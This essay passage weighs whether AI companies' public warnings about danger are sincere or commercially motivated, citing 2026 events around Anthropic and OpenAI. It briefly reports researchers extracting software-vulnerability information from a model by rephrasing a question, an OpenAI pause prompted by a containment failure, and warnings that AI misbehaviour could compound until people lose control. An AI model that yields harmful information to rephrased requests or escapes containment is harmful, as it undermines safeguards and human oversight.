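A sincere warning can still be good marketing. An executive who believes AI is dangerous will probably say so more often if the warning seems to impress investors than if it seems to drive them away. Commercial interest would then affect how often the public heard the warning, even though the executive honestly believed it.

### What a warning costs

If warnings hurt the companies that made them, companies would have less reason to exaggerate. Anthropic has had serious trouble with the US government, but that trouble is only weakly linked to its warnings. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the government blacklisted the company twice in 2026. The March blacklisting followed a clash over military use of its models. The June one came after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found they could get information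 about software vulnerabilities from its new Fable 5 model by rephrasing a question. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline.

Neither case was a punishment for talking about extinction. But David Linthicum, a technology analyst, thought that companies that build something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to intervene. Years of warnings may have made officials quicker to act, but Roytburg's account doesn't establish that. Sacks's hostility is a clearer example of political harm, because he attacked the warnings themselves while advising the president.

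Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had also unsettled some of their start-up customers, and that the effect on Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings was unclear. A start-up that has built its product on Claude has good reason to worry if Anthropic says it will improve Claude more slowly. Baker worried about a wider harm, since public dislike of AI has fed opposition to new data centres.

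The benefits are just as hard to measure. Anthropic's warnings didn't frighten investors away from its record share sale, but it's impossible to tell whether they raised the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Warnings may also have improved the industry's chances of influencing the rules that Congress was considering in September.

Sacks proposed his own test that month. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", Berkowitz reported. OpenAI's second pause began eight days later, but it counts only slightly in the company's favour because a containment failure had prompted it.

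### How both charges could be true

As the economic theory suggested, a company that followed only its commercial interest might exaggerate the danger of future AI and understate the danger of the model it is selling now. It might also stress the danger from rivals, because that makes its own work look necessary. Anthropic's public statements provide examples for both its own models and its rivals', current and future.

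| | Anthropic's own models | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| Present danger | Played down: it called the flaws in Fable 5 minor (June 2026) | Weak example: it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reveal the same information (June 2026) |
| Future danger | Stressed: misbehaviour could compound until people lose control (June 2026) | Stressed: Chinese projects that don't slow down could pull ahead and threaten national security (September 2026) |

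The example about GPT-5.5 is weak because Anthropic was arguing that Fable 5's ability was ordinary, not warning anyone about OpenAI. It said that rival models could do the same without any trick. Dozens of security executives agreed in an open letter that the ability was normal for any model built to write secure code. Anthropic may therefore have played down the flaw without understating the danger.

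In his September essay, Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. This may well be true, and it also gives Anthropic a reason to keep going. But Axios reported that in January he had also named AI companies themselves as a source of risk, because they control large data centres and some can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

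Anthropic stressed the present danger of Mythos, which seems to contradict the pattern. But it was explaining why it would not release Mythos to the public, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when Anthropic called that model's flaws minor. The difference fits the commercial explanation, but Anthropic could also have been honest about both models, since it had given Fable 5 stronger safeguards. Anthropic later wrote in its prospectus that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons. A company following only its commercial interest would have left this out if the law had let it.

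An honest speaker might also worry more about future AI because it will be more capable. Jacob Coxon, who had no product to protect, drew the same distinction between current and future AI after resigning from Anthropic. Warning about future AI while offering reassurance about current models therefore does not prove that a company is insincere. To show that a company was both exaggerating future danger and understating present danger, a critic would need evidence that its forecasts were more alarming than its researchers' own views, and that its statements about current models played down what its tests had found.

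### What people outside the dispute think

Sacks and Baker invest in technology, safety advocates want the public to take the danger seriously, and AlgorithmWatch campaigns on present harms, so all have a stake in the question. People with less at stake disagree about whether the companies exaggerate or understate the danger. Giansiracusa and Riedl, who work at universities, thought Anthropic and its rivals were overstating how close AI was to improving itself. Kahn thought Amodei had the stronger argument about regulation, which is a different question from whether his warnings are accurate.

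The Next Web considered two readings of the June papers. In the charitable one, the companies believe the risks are real and want rules for everyone. In the uncharitable one, the papers required no sacrifice, and the companies' real commitments are the share filings and new models. The Next Web concluded that the truth was probably somewhere in between. The pauses later that summer made the uncharitable reading harder to defend, because they did require some sacrifice.

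Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two Oxford professors who study the ethics and regulation of technology, argue in *Expert Comment* that while companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public that funds and fuels AI should demand more than promises of economic growth. This demand makes sense whether companies exaggerate or understate the danger.

METR is better placed to judge than any of these observers, because it has read some of Anthropic's internal evidence. It is an AI safety organisation, so it isn't wholly detached. It has mostly agreed with the company's conclusions about the models it reviewed, so its reviews give little support to the idea that Anthropic greatly exaggerates or understates the danger of those models. The reviews can't settle whether Amodei's warnings about future AI are exaggerated, because future models can't be tested yet.
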